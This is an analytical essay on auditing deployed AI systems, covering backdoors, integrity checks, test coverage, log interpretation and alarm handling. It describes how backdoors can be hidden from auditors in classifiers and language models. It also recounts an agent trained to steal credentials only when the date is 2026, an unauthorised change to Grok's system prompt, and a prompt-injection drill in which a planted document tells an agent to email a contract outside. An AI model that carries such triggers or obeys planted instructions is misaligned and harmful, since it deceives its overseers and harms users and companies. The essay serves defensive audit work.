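Anyone without the private key would have to forge a signature to find an application that the two models treat differently. An auditor who can only send inputs and read answers therefore has no feasible way to find the backdoor. She might find it by inspecting the model's files, which contain the added component.

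A second construction stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to two kinds of simple network, each with a single layer of random features. Training normally starts from random numbers, but the dishonest company uses numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. To tell the resulting model from an honest one, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

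Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in certain small networks that an auditor with the weights cannot detect. For such an auditor, the proof does not support their broader conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. A client could supply the random numbers instead, but the company training the model would then have to prove that it used them, which takes considerably more work than the training itself.

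Two papers from 2026 extend the idea to deeper networks. In one, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa study networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. A dishonest trainer can generate this matrix so that she knows a secret pattern that barely changes the output when added to any input. Honest models contain such patterns too, but nobody can feasibly find them. An inspector has almost nothing to detect, because the main difference between a backdoored model and an honest one is what the trainer knows. Language models as usually built don't meet the paper's conditions, because their first layer is learned.

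*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to alter finished image classifiers and hide the changes under random noise. On one standard set of images, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The paper's proof of undetectability compares the altered model with a noisy version of the original, so it doesn't apply when the defender has the original. If the original's developer had signed it, a digest check would expose the change.

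### Backdoors in language models

How well a backdoor in a language model can be hidden depends heavily on how it was inserted. An outsider may only be able to add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method cannot hide a trigger the way cryptography can. The model has to learn the trigger from labeled examples, so a defender with as many examples can train another model to recognise it. If the trigger is too complex to learn, the backdoored model won't learn it either, and the attack fails.

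Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacked models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than chance.

The proof assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has none. In one experiment, an existing search method found good enough examples when the trigger was a set of up to eight phrases that all had to appear, but it usually failed with ten.

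A dishonest developer can also set the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 method that uses cryptography to build a backdoor into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, so that only someone with the key can trigger it. Kaneko's result is therefore reassuring about outsiders who poison training data, but not about the company that trains the model.

Scanners can find many ordinary backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model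 tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models and found part of the trigger phrase for each one from the weights alone. An attacker could design a backdoor to evade this method.

An auditor should run such scanners, but a clean result mainly rules out attackers who did not prepare for them.

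### The same weights in a different service

Even a harmless model can behave badly when other parts of the service change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' responses worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Effect | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
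| A wrong setting on some servers | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Three models, for between four days and just over a week |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices | One model for certain, and possibly two others |

Whether the compiler bug appeared depended on how many requests the chip was processing together and on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. Someone reading only Anthropic's source code could easily have missed the bug, because it was in the compiler, the program that translated that code for the chips.

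Anthropic's own engineers had deployed these changes, so a check against the company's latest approved version would have passed. Comparing the system with the auditor's March copy would have shown only that the serving code had changed, which is normal for a service that engineers keep updating.

xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong twice in 2025 because of changes outside the model. On 14 May, someone changed its system prompt without permission, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that the change skipped the usual code review. xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts.

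In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made other antisemitic posts. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model. The company called the update "independent of the underlying language model" and said it had been active for 16 hours.

A signed manifest that included the system prompt would have exposed the May change, because nobody with authority had approved it. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that the July update was unauthorised, so the company would presumably have signed it like any other release. Publishing the prompts did not prevent the July update, and it doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use.

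### Tests cover only some conditions

Anthropic had tested the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that an instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

The bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions on the version staff used to look for it.

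These faults concerned code quality, not safety, but safety tests can miss problems for the same reasons. Suppose the auditor gave her company's agent 3,000 tasks in March and it did nothing harmful. Even if those tasks were a random sample of its real work, the true rate of harmful actions could be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about six of the 6,240 emails it sent by the end of May would be harmful.

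The limit could be much higher if the tests differ from real use in a way that affects the system's behavior. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose makers trained it to steal credentials only when the system date is in 2026. The user sees the same answer either way, but in 2026 the agent makes one extra tool call. Any number of tests with a 2025 date would miss the theft, and so would checking only the visible answers in 2026. A second writer that records tool calls would catch the theft, but only after it had happened.

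New tools and permissions also make old test results less relevant. In Zhao's invented company, the agent may email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. A matching digest shows that nobody has changed this setting, but not that anyone tested the agent with that permission. If the company gives the agent a web browser in April and signs the new configuration, the integrity checks will pass again, but the March tests did not cover an agent with a browser.

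Results can vary widely even on tasks that sound the same. Zhao reports a benchmark that used 1,187 configurations from six sources to test rules for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. The rules came from the best-known security guidance for agents. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, they scored 0.65 overall, but between 0.41 and 0.96 on the individual sources. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order of items in the file got a perfect score because of how the dataset was built. A company that quotes the overall score tells its customers little about how the rules would perform on its own agents.

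### Reading a log entry

Suppose a complete and accurate log shows that the agent emailed a contract to an address. The email is routine if the recipient is a party to the contract, but a serious breach if it went to a competitor. The auditor needs the contract and some knowledge of the business to tell which.

A program can check some rules, such as a ban on emailing addresses outside an approved list. Checking others, such as Zhao's example that the agent "discloses no identifying information", requires interpreting what the agent writes. A customer's name is easy to search for, but a description of her job and illness may identify her just as well.

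Approvals are also hard to interpret. A record from the authorization server can show that someone signed in as a certain employee and approved that exact recipient and attachment, but not whether the employee read the attachment or understood what the agent would do with it.

Asking people to approve every action separately may make this worse, because they can slip into automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. Zhao suggests letting a person approve a limited batch of actions instead. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of either ability, and Beshane writes that logging can support human oversight but does not satisfy the legal duty by itself.

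The auditor can still look for signs that people are not reading what they approve. If an employee has approved 5,000 emails, refused none, and usually taken two seconds on each, the approvals provide very little assurance. She could also insert a few requests that any careful reader would refuse and count how many are approved.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

The number of actions to review makes all this harder. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and one of them is harmful. A monitoring program that always catches the harmful action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 101 alarms. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, checking them all takes about five hours a day. If the company doesn't pay for that time, the harmful action will be in the log, but nobody will have seen it.

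People can also see a warning and fail to connect it with its cause. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic received complaints from early August but could not easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day a routine change began sending more requests to the wrong servers, but the company did not immediately connect the two. Its privacy rules, though reasonable, also slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

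Staff at LiteLLM and OpenAI had noticed warning signs by late May, months or weeks before the LiteLLM and Hugging Face attacks. Better logs would not have helped in either case, because the companies did not act in time on what their staff already knew.

### Why the integrity checks are still necessary

The integrity checks are still useful because every safety finding is about a particular system. In March the auditor learns how one set of weights behaves with one prompt and one set of tools. She can apply that finding to what users got in May only if she knows they got the same system or knows exactly what had changed.

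An evaluator also needs to verify that the system hasn't changed before she can combine evidence from different dates. If 3,000 tests in March and 3,000 in June all pass, she can reduce her upper limit on the rate of harm from 0.1% to 0.05%, provided both sets tested the same system in comparable conditions. If the operator replaced the model in between, she has two separate limits of 0.1%, one for each model.

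Explaining an incident also requires knowing what was running. When users complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out faults in its API and in the software that runs the models, so it could concentrate on the harness. It later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. An investigator who doesn't know which prompt was in use during the incident can't run this test. She may blame the model for a fault in the prompt, and the company may then retrain the model without fixing the prompt.

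Digests are useful even when the approved model turns out to be harmful. Once somebody finds a backdoor, every operator can check within minutes whether they are running the same file. Operators with a quantised or fine-tuned copy would need a signed record linking it to the original.

Continuously testing a live service makes it less important to compare the model with an old digest, but it doesn't remove the need for trustworthy records. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Such tests measure what users are getting, and they should quickly detect a fault that affects 16% of requests. But a company may need thousands of tests to detect a rare harm, and it may have updated the model before it finishes them. The results are also the company's own records, so an outsider has to know that nobody has edited them or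 left out the bad ones.

### What the auditor has to add

To draw any conclusions about safety, the auditor needs evaluation, monitoring, and evidence that people responded to alarms, all of which depend on the integrity checks.

| Addition | What to ask for | What the integrity checks contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests of the whole service, with its real prompt, tools and permissions, repeated after each significant change | Digests that identify the version tested |
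| Monitoring | Automatic checks on the agent's actions in use, including attempts that the harness refused | A complete record from a second writer |
| Response to alarms | Who looked at each alarm and when, what they concluded, and what they changed | Timestamps that make backdating difficult |

The last row is the easiest to satisfy on paper. Marking an alarm "reviewed", like recording an approval, doesn't show that anyone thought about it. It is more convincing if the company can show that it acted on the alarm, for example by withdrawing a permission an hour later. The auditor can check the withdrawal against the configuration's signed history.

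She can also test the response directly. With management's permission, but without warning the people who handle alarms, she could send the agent a document instructing it to email a dummy contract to an address she controls. She would record whether the agent obeyed, whether the monitoring program raised an alarm, and how long it took someone to act. Ten successful drills would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, so drills are better at exposing a faulty response than at proving that the response works.
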